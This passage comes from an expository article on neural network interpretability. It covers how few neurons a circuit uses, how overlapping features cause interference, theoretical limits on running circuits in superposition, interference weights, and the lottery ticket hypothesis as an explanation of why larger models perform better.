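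About 200 of the model's about 459,000 neurons, or 0.04 percent, were enough to preserve nearly all of the difference, and freezing those 200 instead removed nearly all of it. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the 200 may include the same neuron more than once, and the true share may be lower.

The size of a circuit depends heavily on the choice of unit. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they looked at the numbers each neuron layer adds to the residual stream instead of at the neurons themselves. Each of those numbers mixes contributions from thousands of neurons.

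The 200 neurons only determine whether the verb is singular or plural. The frozen neurons still supply their average activity, which can carry information common to the test sentences, such as that a verb comes next. The attention heads also keep working normally. So the result doesn't mean that a model could write a grammatical sentence with 200 neurons.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether different tasks use different parts of a network. They compared six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 percent of units with the largest estimated effect. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and whole layers of neurons as the units,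 and once with single neurons.

| | Heads and whole neuron layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost when deleting the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When circuits were made of large units, such as whole layers of neurons, every example of a task used nearly the same units, but so did examples of other tasks. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks included the same 14 of its 28 neuron layers. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can use the same layer without sharing any neurons.

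Single neurons gave the opposite result. Deleting a task's own neurons usually hurt performance on it much more than deleting another task's neurons, and the circuits barely overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same test. But few neurons recurred from one example to the next, roughly 1,000 per task, or 0.4 percent of the model. Far fewer neurons than large units recurred at every limit tested, down to 1 percent, which suggests that the fixed limit of 10 percent didn't cause the low recurrence by filling each example's list with irrelevant neurons.

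Part of the pattern also depends on how researchers estimate the effects. Li and Subramani used two estimation methods, and the table shows the results of one. For large units, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23 percent of their combined units, while the circuits that the same method found for two different tasks shared 56 percent. These experiments are therefore better evidence that tasks rely on different neurons than they are evidence of exactly which neurons a task needs.

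### Sparse on each input, dense overall

A network can use a small part of itself on every input and still use nearly all of itself overall. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each live subcomponent is needed at about one token position in 49 on average. If all of them were equally likely to be needed, and independently of each other, a passage of 100 tokens would use

1 − (1 − 205/9,972)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

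of them. The real share is lower, because the model needs some subcomponents for almost every token and others for very few. But over enough text it needs all of them, since the rest don't count as alive. Oskin found the same pattern in a different model.

A model can thus use only 2 percent of its mechanisms on every token and still have no spare capacity, because a mechanism that is inactive on 98 percent of tokens can still be necessary, like the weight c in the three-weight model. If the small model has spare capacity, it is more likely to be in the rank that no subcomponent seems to use, such as most of the second layer's query matrix, or in mechanisms that could work just as well with fewer weights.

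Judging by circuits like the one for subject-verb agreement, researchers have so far probably traced well below 1 percent of a large model's weights to circuits they understand. The 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement have about 2.5 million weights, or 0.03 percent of Llama 3.1 8B. Even 100 circuits of this size with no overlap would cover only 3 percent, and researchers can identify the neurons that matter without understanding how they work.

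Some of the unexplained weights may be in use, because tracing circuits is slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they worked out by hand, in networks designed to be easy to read. Bushnaq and colleagues had an AI model write a short label for each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents, but they traced only a few predictions through the network and did not try to explain all 150 parts involved in predicting the word "her". Their method would also take a lot of computation to apply to a large model, because the network that assigns importance to each subcomponent has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it describes.

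## How circuits share weights and disturb one another

In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, circuits that aren't needed for a sentence still add a little noise, called interference, to the prediction. Interference arises because circuits share a stream, neurons and weights, and it limits how many circuits a network of fixed size can run.

### The noise from overlapping features

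A stream 4,096 numbers wide can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that must give some of them overlapping directions. The overlap between two directions is the dot product of their unit vectors. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles, and −1 for opposite ones.

Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, which is 1/64, or 0.016, for *d* = 4,096. If we turn the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square averages 1/*d*. The squared overlap therefore also averages 1/*d*.

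These small overlaps add up when many features are active. Suppose a later layer reads feature *i* by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction, wᵢ. If each feature *j* is present with strength fⱼ, the layer gets

reading of feature *i* = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call cross-talk. If *k* other features are active with strength 1, the sum has *k* terms of typical size 1/√*d*. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and the sum has a typical size of

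√(*k*/*d*)

For *d* = 4,096, the noise is 0.11 with 50 active features and 0.31 with 400.

Raising the noise from 0.11 to 0.31 can cause many more false detections. Suppose the network counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5, and the noise is roughly normally distributed. With 50 active features, about 3 in a million absent features would be counted as present, compared with about 55,000 in a million with 400 active features.

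A cleverer arrangement of the directions would hardly help. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap, which works out to an average of at least

(*n* − *d*) / (*d* × (*n* − 1))

per pair for *n* features. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the best possible arrangement has 96 percent of the average squared overlap of a random one. Training can do little about the total, but it can choose which features overlap.

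### When sharing a dimension pays

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features that share one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. The network stores the single number

h = f₁ − f₂

The network estimates the first feature as h if h is positive and as zero otherwise, and it estimates the second in the same way from −h. Both estimates are right unless both features are active, in which case h is zero and so are both estimates. This happens with probability *p*², so the average squared error is 2*p*². If the network stored only the first feature and always estimated the second as zero, the average squared error would be *p*.

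Sharing therefore reduces the error whenever *p* is below one half. For features active 1 percent of the time, it cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. This reduction depends on the neurons' nonlinear function, which removes the negative readings. A purely linear reading cannot account for more than half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are.

Sharing causes little interference if the features are rarely active together. Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a triangle, with overlaps of −½. When only one is active, the network recovers it perfectly, because the interference on the other two is negative and the neurons remove it. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so later layers receive the same signal as when all three are absent. A network works best when the features that share dimensions rarely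 occur together, such as "this passage is in Korean" and "this passage is in Python code", and those that often occur together are kept apart.

Scherlis and colleagues proposed a measure in 2022 of how much of a dimension each feature gets, called feature capacity:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, scaled by how strongly the network represents it, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature with no overlaps has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and each in the triangle has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions have an average capacity of at most 0.041.

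In the simplified model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed, the most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between can share dimensions if their values are usually near zero and occasionally large. A network can therefore leave out a feature because it isn't worth the interference it would cause. In this way, a model can run out of room even when every weight could still hold more information.

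But feature capacity doesn't measure how much room is left. By this measure, two features that share a dimension use all of it, although four features might share two dimensions more efficiently, or a third might fit into the same dimension with only a small loss of accuracy for the other two. A capacity of ½ also doesn't mean that the network recovers the feature half as well. In the example with *p* = 1 percent, the network accounts for 99 percent of each feature's variation.

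### Why computing takes more room than storing

A network that only had to store features would hardly ever run out of room. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds that the number of features a layer can hold and still recover grows exponentially with *d*/*k*, the width divided by the number of active features, when this ratio is large enough. Computing with stored features is much harder, so such results don't mean that networks can run exponentially many circuits, though some readers take them that way.

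Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first limits on such computation. They consider a network that receives many on-off features in superposition and must compute many new ones, also in superposition, ready for the next layer. A new feature might be active when two particular old ones are, such as "in French" and "about cooking".

Their lower bound comes from counting, like the one for storing facts. Consider an even simpler job, which is to rearrange *M* features so that each one leaves in the direction that another had before. There are *M*! possible rearrangements, so the weights must hold at least

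log₂ *M*! ≈ *M* × (log₂ *M* − 1.44) bits

At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 60 million bits, enough to specify a rearrangement of about 3 million features. In general, *n* neurons can compute a number of features at most proportional to *n*²/log *n*. This limit applies to every network design, and Adler and Shavit prove a version for networks that make some mistakes.

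This limit doesn't apply to storing features, because almost any set of random directions will work and the weights don't need to record a particular arrangement. But a computation has to connect specific features to each other, and the weights must specify every connection.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit. It computes *M* combinations of two features without errors, using roughly √*M* × log *M* neurons. That size is enough only when no more than a handful of features are active at once. Allowing *v* active features multiplies it by a factor that grows as *v* × 2^*v* × log *M*′, where *M*′ is the number of input features. At *v* = 10, this factor is already about 10,000 before the logarithm is included, so the design could not work in a model with 50 active features per token.

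*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes another design, which inserts extra layers to correct errors. It lets a network of width *d* imitate a very deep logical circuit about *d*^1.5 wide. For *d* = 4,096, ignoring constant factors, that is about 260,000 features per layer, compared with 1.4 million for *n*²/log₂ *n*. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that Adler and Shavit's network removes the noise completely by applying a threshold after every stage, whereas Hänni and colleagues' network passes on approximate values.

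### Packing many circuits into one network

Real circuits do more than combine two features. The 2024 Alignment Forum post *Circuits in Superposition*, by researchers at Apollo Research, asks how many small networks of any kind would fit into a large one. If there are *T* small networks with *n* parameters each, and *k* of them are active at a time, the large network needs about

*N* ≈ *k* × *T* × *n*

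parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. The post concludes that "there is no superposition in parameter space". A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but it can't run circuits with more parameters in total than it has itself.

The calculation for networks with several layers was wrong because the noise grew too fast from one layer to the next. A 2025 follow-up, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changed the design but kept the main conclusion. The new design copies each neuron of a circuit to several neurons of the large network and reads its value by averaging the copies. It places the copies so that any two circuits overlap on at most one copy of each neuron. If another circuit disturbs one copy out of six, the average is off by only a sixth of that disturbance.

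The large network's weight matrix is the sum of the matrices needed for each circuit:

W = Σ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ

Uₜ reads circuit *t*'s values from the previous layer by averaging, wₜ contains the circuit's own weights, and Eₜ copies the results to the circuit's neurons in the next layer. A single entry of W can therefore contain contributions from several circuits, so changing it for one circuit also changes it for the others.

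Interference then builds up in two steps. In the first layer, active circuits leak into inactive ones that share neurons with them. The typical size of the leak is

√(*km*/*d*)

In the next layer, the leaked noise flows back from the inactive circuits into the active ones. An inactive circuit's activity is zero, but its weights are still in the matrix and pass on whatever noise they receive. All *T* circuits contribute, which multiplies the noise by √(*Tm*/*d*) and gives

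noise in an active circuit ≈ √(*km*/*d*) × √(*Tm*/*d*) = (*m*/*d*) × √(*kT*)

This noise also accumulates, growing with the square root of the number of layers. A network with only one layer of computation doesn't have this problem, so experiments on such networks can make superposition look easier than it is.

The design only works if the neurons of inactive circuits stay at exactly zero until their input passes a threshold, which stops noise from spreading among them. Without the threshold, every layer would multiply the noise by √(*Tm*/*d*). If the circuits had four times as many neurons in total as the large network, the noise would double in each layer. The calculation also assumes that the weights of different circuits are unrelated, so that their errors don't all point in the same direction.

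A network can hold about *d*²/(*km*²) circuits if the average noise must stay below the signal, but only about *d*²/(*k*²*m*²) if every circuit must be protected on every input. The numbers below are for a network with 4,096 neurons per layer and circuits that each need four of them, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Circuits active at once | Circuits that fit if the average noise is small | Circuits that fit if none may ever fail |
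|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 105,000 | 10,500 |
| 50 | 21,000 | 420 |

Without sharing, each circuit would get four neurons of its own, and 1,024 circuits would fit. So when 50 circuits are active and no failures are allowed, this kind of sharing fits fewer circuits than no sharing would.

How much a model can learn therefore depends on its number of parameters, how many circuits run at once and how much noise they can tolerate. The noise grows with the square root of the number of circuits, so if they tolerate half as much noise, the model has room for only a quarter as many. A network can also reach its noise limit while it seems nearly empty. The formula *N* ≈ *kTn* implies that with 50 active circuits, the parameters of all the network's circuits can add up to only about 2 percent of its total.

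Spare capacity in such a network would be a matter of degree, with no fixed number of slots for circuits. Adding 1 percent more circuits increases the noise in all of them by about 0.5 percent, and training will still add them as long as they lower the loss by more than the extra noise raises it.

### A test with 557 circuits

Formulas that ignore constant factors can greatly overestimate what networks of realistic size can do. *Rotations in Superposition*, a post from December 2025, tested the design with hand-written weights. Each circuit had four neurons per layer. Two held a point in a plane, and the circuit rotated that point by a fixed angle in every layer. The other two recorded whether the circuit was switched on. The researchers put 557 circuits into a network 1,000 neurons wide, which would have fitted only 250 without sharing.

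Most circuits worked for two or three rotations before noise drowned out the result. All 557 did better than guessing for two rotations when one circuit was active at a time, but for only one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on others, a process the researchers call a "seizure".

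The formula for circuits that may never fail gives 62,500 circuits when one is active, over a hundred times the 557 the researchers used. Those 557 together had about 9,000 weights of their own in each layer, while the large network had a million. In this design, noise became a problem long before the network ran out of parameters. Training might find better solutions, as it did at first for storing facts.

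Language models can memorise a lot even though independent circuits take up so much capacity. The post suggests that this is possible because looking up a fact takes few steps, so noise has little time to build up. Facts also aren't independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model can use the same neurons for both instead of keeping them separate.

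One of the researchers had also begun to split the weights of GPT-2 Small into simple parts. He rarely found more parts than there are neurons in a layer, so he doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight. These results were very early, but Bushnaq and colleagues later found something similar in their small model, which had about 10,000 subcomponents in 28 million weights. If he is right, models have far fewer circuits than the theoretical limit allows. They may still have no room for new ones, because the noise may already be as high as the existing circuits can tolerate.

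*Circuits in Superposition 2* also predicts that each circuit uses only a small fraction of a network's neurons, because every connection that carries signal also carries noise. The small circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B fits this prediction. In preliminary experiments with small trained networks, circuits connected to few neurons only when the researchers added noise to the inputs, like the noise that earlier layers would add.

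### Whether training finds such solutions

Showing that a network could compute in superposition is easier than showing that training makes it do so. In one small test, a network must apply the same simple nonlinear function to each of its inputs, using fewer neurons than inputs. In the first version of this test, the network seemed to compute in superposition, but researchers showed in 2025 that it had not.

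*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that it does with a different loss, which raises each error to the fourth power instead of squaring it. With squared errors, getting one feature completely wrong (an error of 1) adds as much to the loss as getting 100 features slightly wrong (an error of 0.1 each). With fourth powers it adds 100 times as much, so training favours small errors on many features over large errors on a few. In the trained network, each feature had its own small set of neurons, and these sets overlapped, much as in the hand-written designs.

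A language model's loss differs from both of these. It penalises a confident wrong prediction heavily, which might favour many small errors over a few large ones, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

Interference can disappear when only one circuit is active at a time. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes a network, designed by Gibson in 2025, that runs one of many small circuits at a time without error. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that stores whole networks in a single set of weights and retrieves them one by one. Each network could be trained for thousands of steps with little effect on the others. Language models can't avoid interference this way, because even the small one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed needs many mechanisms for every token.

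### Connections that no circuit needs

When features overlap, so do the connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition. The three features in a triangle are a simple example. Suppose a network only has to squeeze them into two dimensions and then restore them. It needs a matrix W with six numbers, two for each feature. To see how each feature affects the others, multiply the matrix by its own transpose:

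| | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From feature 1** | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| **From feature 2** | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| **From feature 3** | −½ | −½ | 1 |

The nine entries are virtual weights, which come from multiplying real ones. The three entries of 1 are the intended connections. The six entries of −½ are interference weights, which exist only because the features share two dimensions. Changing the six real weights can't make all the interference weights zero while keeping the 1s, because the resulting table would have rank 3, and two dimensions allow a rank of at most 2.

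Sharing a weight isn't always harmful, though. If the network has to double two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both without interference.

Olah and colleagues could tell useful weights from interference weights in their toy networks by training twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were similar both times, while the interference weights were unrelated. But in a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, both kinds of weights had similar sizes, so deleting small weights would not separate them.

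The 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread study that found the harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" looked for interference weights throughout its one-layer language model, whose stream is 256 numbers wide. The researchers expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights, which connect tokens, positions and 4,096 transcoder features to each other and to the possible next tokens.

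They then measured two properties of the virtual weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight *w* that leads directly to the score of a possible next token, it is

effectiveness = ½ *w*² × average of [*s*² *p*(1 − *p*)]

where *s* is the strength of the input and *p* is the probability the model gives to that token. A large weight has little effect if the token is never plausible when the input is active. A weight's helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when the researchers remove it, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness.

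One prediction shows how the model copes with interference. The model has to predict the "E" that follows "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". Three paths lead to the output, and each gives its highest score to a different wrong token: "Mrs" for the direct path from the current token, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the neurons. But all three also give "E" a fairly high score, so its total is high when the model adds the scores. Errors that differ from path to path partly cancel, as the random overlaps do in the formula for noise.

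Most virtual weights have almost no effect. The researchers deleted them, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not seen.

| Virtual weights kept | Number kept | Compared with the real parameters | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 63 times as many | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 times as many | 0.011 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 times as many | 0.070 nats |

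With only 1 percent left, about as many as the model has real parameters, its predictions were much worse.

In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, about 13 percent had no effect, and 40 percent or so were harmful. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was about 8 percent of the total help. The weights with the largest effects were all helpful, and the largest harmful effects were at most a tenth the size of the largest helpful ones. Training evidently got the important connections right and left many small errors elsewhere.

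### Why this is crowding rather than idleness

Deleting virtual weights frees no parameters, so a model that loses only 0.01 nats when researchers delete 70 percent of them isn't necessarily mostly idle. The model can't store anything new in the connection from "IN" to "utions", because that connection has no parameter of its own. It is computed from the 256 numbers that represent "IN" and the 256 that determine the score of "utions", all of which also contribute to thousands of other connections. Changing them to remove one harmful connection would disturb many helpful ones.

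The harmful weights are therefore the best evidence of crowding. If gradient descent could adjust each connection separately, it would soon remove any that only raised the loss. But some of the harm may simply come from too little training. The model trained on only 98 million tokens, or 34 per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. Longer training might have removed some harmful connections without any extra capacity.

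The number of helpful weights is a poor measure of how much of its capacity a model uses, because a nearly empty model could produce similar numbers. If the sample is representative, this model has about 158 million helpful weights, or 54 for each real parameter, and the most important 8 million or so provide 90 percent of the total help. Each parameter therefore serves many connections at once. But this would also be true if the model used only one of the stream's 256 dimensions. Each of the 4,096 tokens would need one parameter to write to that dimension, and each of the 4,096 possible next tokens would need one to read from it. These 8,192 parameters would create almost 17 million virtual weights, and perhaps half of them would be helpful.

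The count also depends on the basis, meaning the units that the connections link. Suppose the model has learned that a French noun usually follows a French article. If every token is a separate unit, this takes a connection from each article to each noun, which might be thousands of helpful weights. If "French article" and "French noun" are units, it takes one. The researchers suspect that a better basis would need far fewer weights, and they think finding one is the most promising way forward. Until someone does, nobody can tell from these numbers how many separate things the model has learned.

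### The same number of weights on more neurons

If interference limits what a network can do, reducing it should improve performance without extra parameters. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by spreading a network's weights over more neurons.

In the simplest task, the network receives 32 inputs in eight groups of four, and each input is on or off. The right answer is "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group are on. The network has one layer of eight neurons, so each neuron could respond to one group, but after training several neurons responded to a mixture of groups. The network got 78.7 percent of its answers right.

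Kong and colleagues then split every neuron in two, giving each new neuron half of the incoming weights. Each new neuron also needs an outgoing weight, so they deleted the smallest weights elsewhere to keep the total the same. They then gave the split network and the original the same amount of extra training. The split network's accuracy rose to 99.4 percent when they kept the inputs of each group together, and to 88.7 percent even when they split the inputs at random.

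Random splitting helps because it separates groups that used to share a neuron. If each neuron receives a fraction 1/*α* of the inputs, the chance that it receives all eight inputs of two particular groups is about 1/*α*⁸. There are *α* times as many neurons, so the expected number that receive all the inputs of both groups falls by a factor of *α*⁷, or 128 when *α* = 2. But random splitting can also break up a group. If eight neurons are each split in half, about four groups in ten would have no neuron that receives all four of their inputs, which probably explains why random splitting worked less well.

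Kong and colleagues also measured feature capacity in shorter training runs. For 32 inputs, the total rose from 3.9 in the original networks to 7.0 when splitting kept groups together and 6.8 when it was random. The two kinds of splitting reduced overlap almost equally, so the remaining difference in accuracy must come from something feature capacity doesn't measure, such as whether any neuron still receives a whole group.

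The method also worked on photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object. The network received a summary of each image from a larger model called CLIP.

| Task | Neurons before splitting | Original network | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 3 | 63.5% | 79.8% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 10 | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
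| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |

Less interference could explain these gains, but so could the extra numbers that splitting gives the last layer to work with. A layer of three neurons passes on only three numbers, which is very little for telling ten kinds of clothing apart. Kong and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing networks whose split neurons received separate inputs with others that had just as many neurons and weights, but whose split neurons could share inputs. The second group generally did worse, so having more neurons can't be the whole explanation.

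The benefit was modest when measured in parameters. On CIFAR-100, a split network that started with 32 neurons matched an ordinary one with 1.2 times as many weights. The benefit also shrank as the original network got wider, but much more of it remained when Kong and colleagues increased the number of object types along with the number of neurons. Language models are much wider than these networks but also have far more to represent, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on a transformer.

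## Why extra room may help a mechanism form

Kong and colleagues improved small networks by spreading the same number of weights over more neurons, so size can help a network in ways besides storing more information. Greater size may also help a mechanism form. For example, the circuit that completes "Marta" with "Kowalska" may not lower the loss until both of its heads work, which would leave gradient descent with no slope to follow.

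Two accounts describe what size does during pretraining. On the search account, a large network starts with so many random combinations of weights that some are already slightly useful, so training is more likely to find a good, simple solution. On the storage account, training learns the circuit that lowers the loss most, then the next most valuable one, and so on until capacity runs out. A larger network therefore learns more circuits, including less valuable ones that a smaller network has no room for.

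The search account suggests how the name circuit could get started. The post *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, building on an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, argues that an untrained network may happen to have a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. This gives later heads a faint signal about what came before, enough to make one of them slightly useful. Each improvement in one head then makes the other more useful, so training improves both at an increasing rate and the circuit appears suddenly.

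### The lottery ticket hypothesis

The search account draws on a puzzle about image networks. Engineers could delete 90 percent of a trained network's weights, but a network that small did worse when trained from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a randomly initialised, dense network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from the same starting weights, can match the whole network's test accuracy in at most as many steps.

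Formally, let θ₀ be the starting weights and *m* a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep. The whole network reaches its lowest validation loss, the loss on examples held back from training, at step *j* with test accuracy *a*. The hypothesis is that for some *m*, training only the marked weights from their values in θ₀ gives

*j*′ ≤ *j*, *a*′ ≥ *a*, and ‖*m*‖₀ ≪ |θ|

where ‖*m*‖₀ is the number of weights kept and |θ| is the total number.

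Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one, they trained the whole network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values, and repeated these steps many times. In a network with 266,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits, a ticket with 21 percent of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38 percent sooner than the whole network did. When they gave the same connections new random starting values, learning took 2.5 times as long as with the original ones, and accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Evidently, both the starting values and the choice of connections mattered.

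Frankle and Carbin also suggested, as a separate and untested conjecture, that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, and that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. The search account needs this conjecture because the hypothesis itself is only that a winning ticket exists. Frankle and Carbin could identify one only after training the whole network.

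The hypothesis needed revision for larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for tickets in ResNet-50, which classifies photographs. The subnetwork they found was 2.4 points less accurate than the whole network and only 0.6 points more accurate than a randomly chosen subnetwork. When they instead reset the weights to their values from early in training, rather than their starting values, they found subnetworks that matched the whole network's accuracy.

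They traced the difference to how soon training settles on one kind of solution. They trained two copies of a network identically up to a chosen point, then on the same data in different orders, and mixed their final weights. When the orders differed from the start, the mixtures were no better than guessing in all but the smallest network. When the orders differed only after 3 percent of training for a small network trained on photographs, or 20 percent for ResNet-50, the mixtures worked about as well as the copies. Subnetworks reached full accuracy only when trained from a point after which their own copies could be mixed with little loss of accuracy. So in larger networks, a ticket depends on what happens early in training as well as on lucky starting weights.

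*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that later studies strongly support the existence of winning tickets, but that nobody has found a practical way to identify them before training. It also quotes Frankle saying that he no longer thinks people should work on them.

### Can a network contain its circuits from the start?

A random network might, by chance, contain small useful circuits before training. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) studies a task called sparse parity, in which a network must learn whether an odd number of a few particular inputs are on, without being told which inputs matter. Wider networks needed fewer examples because they were more likely to start with some neurons that had useful connections.

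A larger network is more likely to start with a neuron connected to the right inputs, but the chance falls sharply as more inputs matter. Suppose, in a simplified case, that there are 50 inputs, three of them matter, and each neuron starts with connections to three random inputs. There are 19,600 possible sets of three. A network with 1,000 neurons has a 5 percent chance that at least one neuron has the right set, and a network with 60,000 neurons has a 95 percent chance. If ten inputs matter and each neuron starts with connections to ten, there are about 10 billion possible sets, and the chance with 60,000 neurons is about 6 in a million. A circuit that recognises dogs must get far more than ten things right, so no network is large enough to start with most circuits that complex.

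Pruning suggests a counterargument, because a network with *N* weights contains 2^*N* subnetworks, and this number grows fast enough to keep up with the number of possible circuits. *Exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* surveys proofs that a random network contains a subnetwork equivalent to any given smaller network, provided the random network is twice as deep and wider by a logarithmic factor. It also describes experiments in which Zhou and colleagues left a network's random weights unchanged and trained only the choice of which to delete. The pruned network recognised 95.3 percent of handwritten digits.

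The researcher John Wentworth objects that pruning is a kind of training. Before pruning, a subnetwork's neurons also receive signals from the rest of the network, so none of them responds specifically to dogs, and nothing would lead gradient descent to strengthen them. Deleting the other connections changes what the neurons compute, so the choice of deletions produces the behaviour that, in the search account, arises by luck.

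Wentworth proposes that the tickets are functions the network can reach by small changes to its starting weights. To a first approximation, a change Δθ turns the network into

f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀)

Each weight contributes one function to this sum. The function describes how the output for every input responds to a small change in that weight. Training only has to set how much of each function to add. A larger network has more functions to combine, so it is more likely to reach a good solution, even if none of its neurons does anything useful at the start.

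The approximation works only if the weights barely move during training, which is roughly true of some very wide networks. It is also hard to use it to explain how circuits form, because the functions stay fixed, so a neuron can't learn to respond to something new. Commenters on the survey doubt that it applies to recent language models and point out that it does substantially worse than real training even for simple networks.

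### Partial matches in a toy network

When the right solution to a task is known, researchers can check how much of it is present before training. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) uses the same kind of task as Kong and colleagues, where the answer is "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group are on. A neuron that supports "yes" needs positive weights from all four inputs in a group, and a neuron that supports "no" needs one positive and three negative weights.

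In an untrained network of 32 neurons, 39 percent of neuron-group pairs had at most one wrong sign. Among the pairs that training later turned into correct patterns, 59 percent had started with at most one wrong sign. Training therefore tended to build on partial matches, as the search account predicts. But many promising pairs didn't become correct patterns, mostly in neurons that also nearly matched several other groups. Extra room can thus help in a second way, by reducing competition between circuits that are still forming.

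The same experiments support Wentworth's objection. In one example, Bebchuk and Shavit took the deletions they had obtained after training and applied them to the untrained weights. Accuracy was already 85.6 percent without any training, because the deletions themselves had created many of the correct patterns.

They also compared networks with different numbers of neurons and weights in the first layer.

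| First layer | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all connections | 256 | 70.7% |
| 32 neurons, a random half of the connections | 256 | 73.6% |
| 32 neurons, the half chosen after training the full network | 256 | 76.7% |
| 32 neurons, all connections | 512 | 77.1% |

Doubling the number of neurons and weights raised accuracy by 6.4 points. A winning ticket with half the weights achieved 6.0 of those points, so the larger network seems to have needed its extra weights mainly to find the solution rather than to store it.

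The comparison supports the search account less than it seems to, because the choice of connections also stores information. Choosing 8 of 16 connections for each of 32 neurons can record up to 437 bits, or 1.7 bits for each remaining weight. That is about half of what Morris and colleagues could store in an ordinary weight. The ticket may therefore store more information than a network with 256 weights in fixed positions. These networks are also tiny and have only one task, so they can't show what a language model does with spare capacity.

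### Search or storage in language models

In July 2026, supporters of the two accounts argued online about why larger language models perform better. One side took the improvement as a sign that predicting text requires an enormous amount of detail, which only a large model can hold. The other side replied that the improvement is just as consistent with the best solution being fairly small, because a larger model might give training more chances to find it.

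Supporters of the search argument also say that training finds a small solution, even when the network has room for a large one, because training is biased towards simple solutions that fit the data. This has some theoretical support. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites a result that if a narrow network can express the right function, a typical larger network trained on the data will also do well on new examples. The last step in the argument is that the number of subnetworks grows exponentially with network size, so a larger network is more likely to contain a good starting point.

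Supporters of the storage account accept that training may be good at finding simple algorithms, but they argue that the model keeps learning after it finds them, because text always contains another algorithm to learn or fact to memorise.

The two accounts predict different things about compression. If the best solution needs a billion weights whatever the size of the model, engineers could delete 90 percent of a 10-billion-parameter model and 99 percent of a 100-billion-parameter one. If training keeps adding circuits, larger models should need more weights, and the share that engineers can delete should stay roughly constant, as long as the larger models also train on enough more text.

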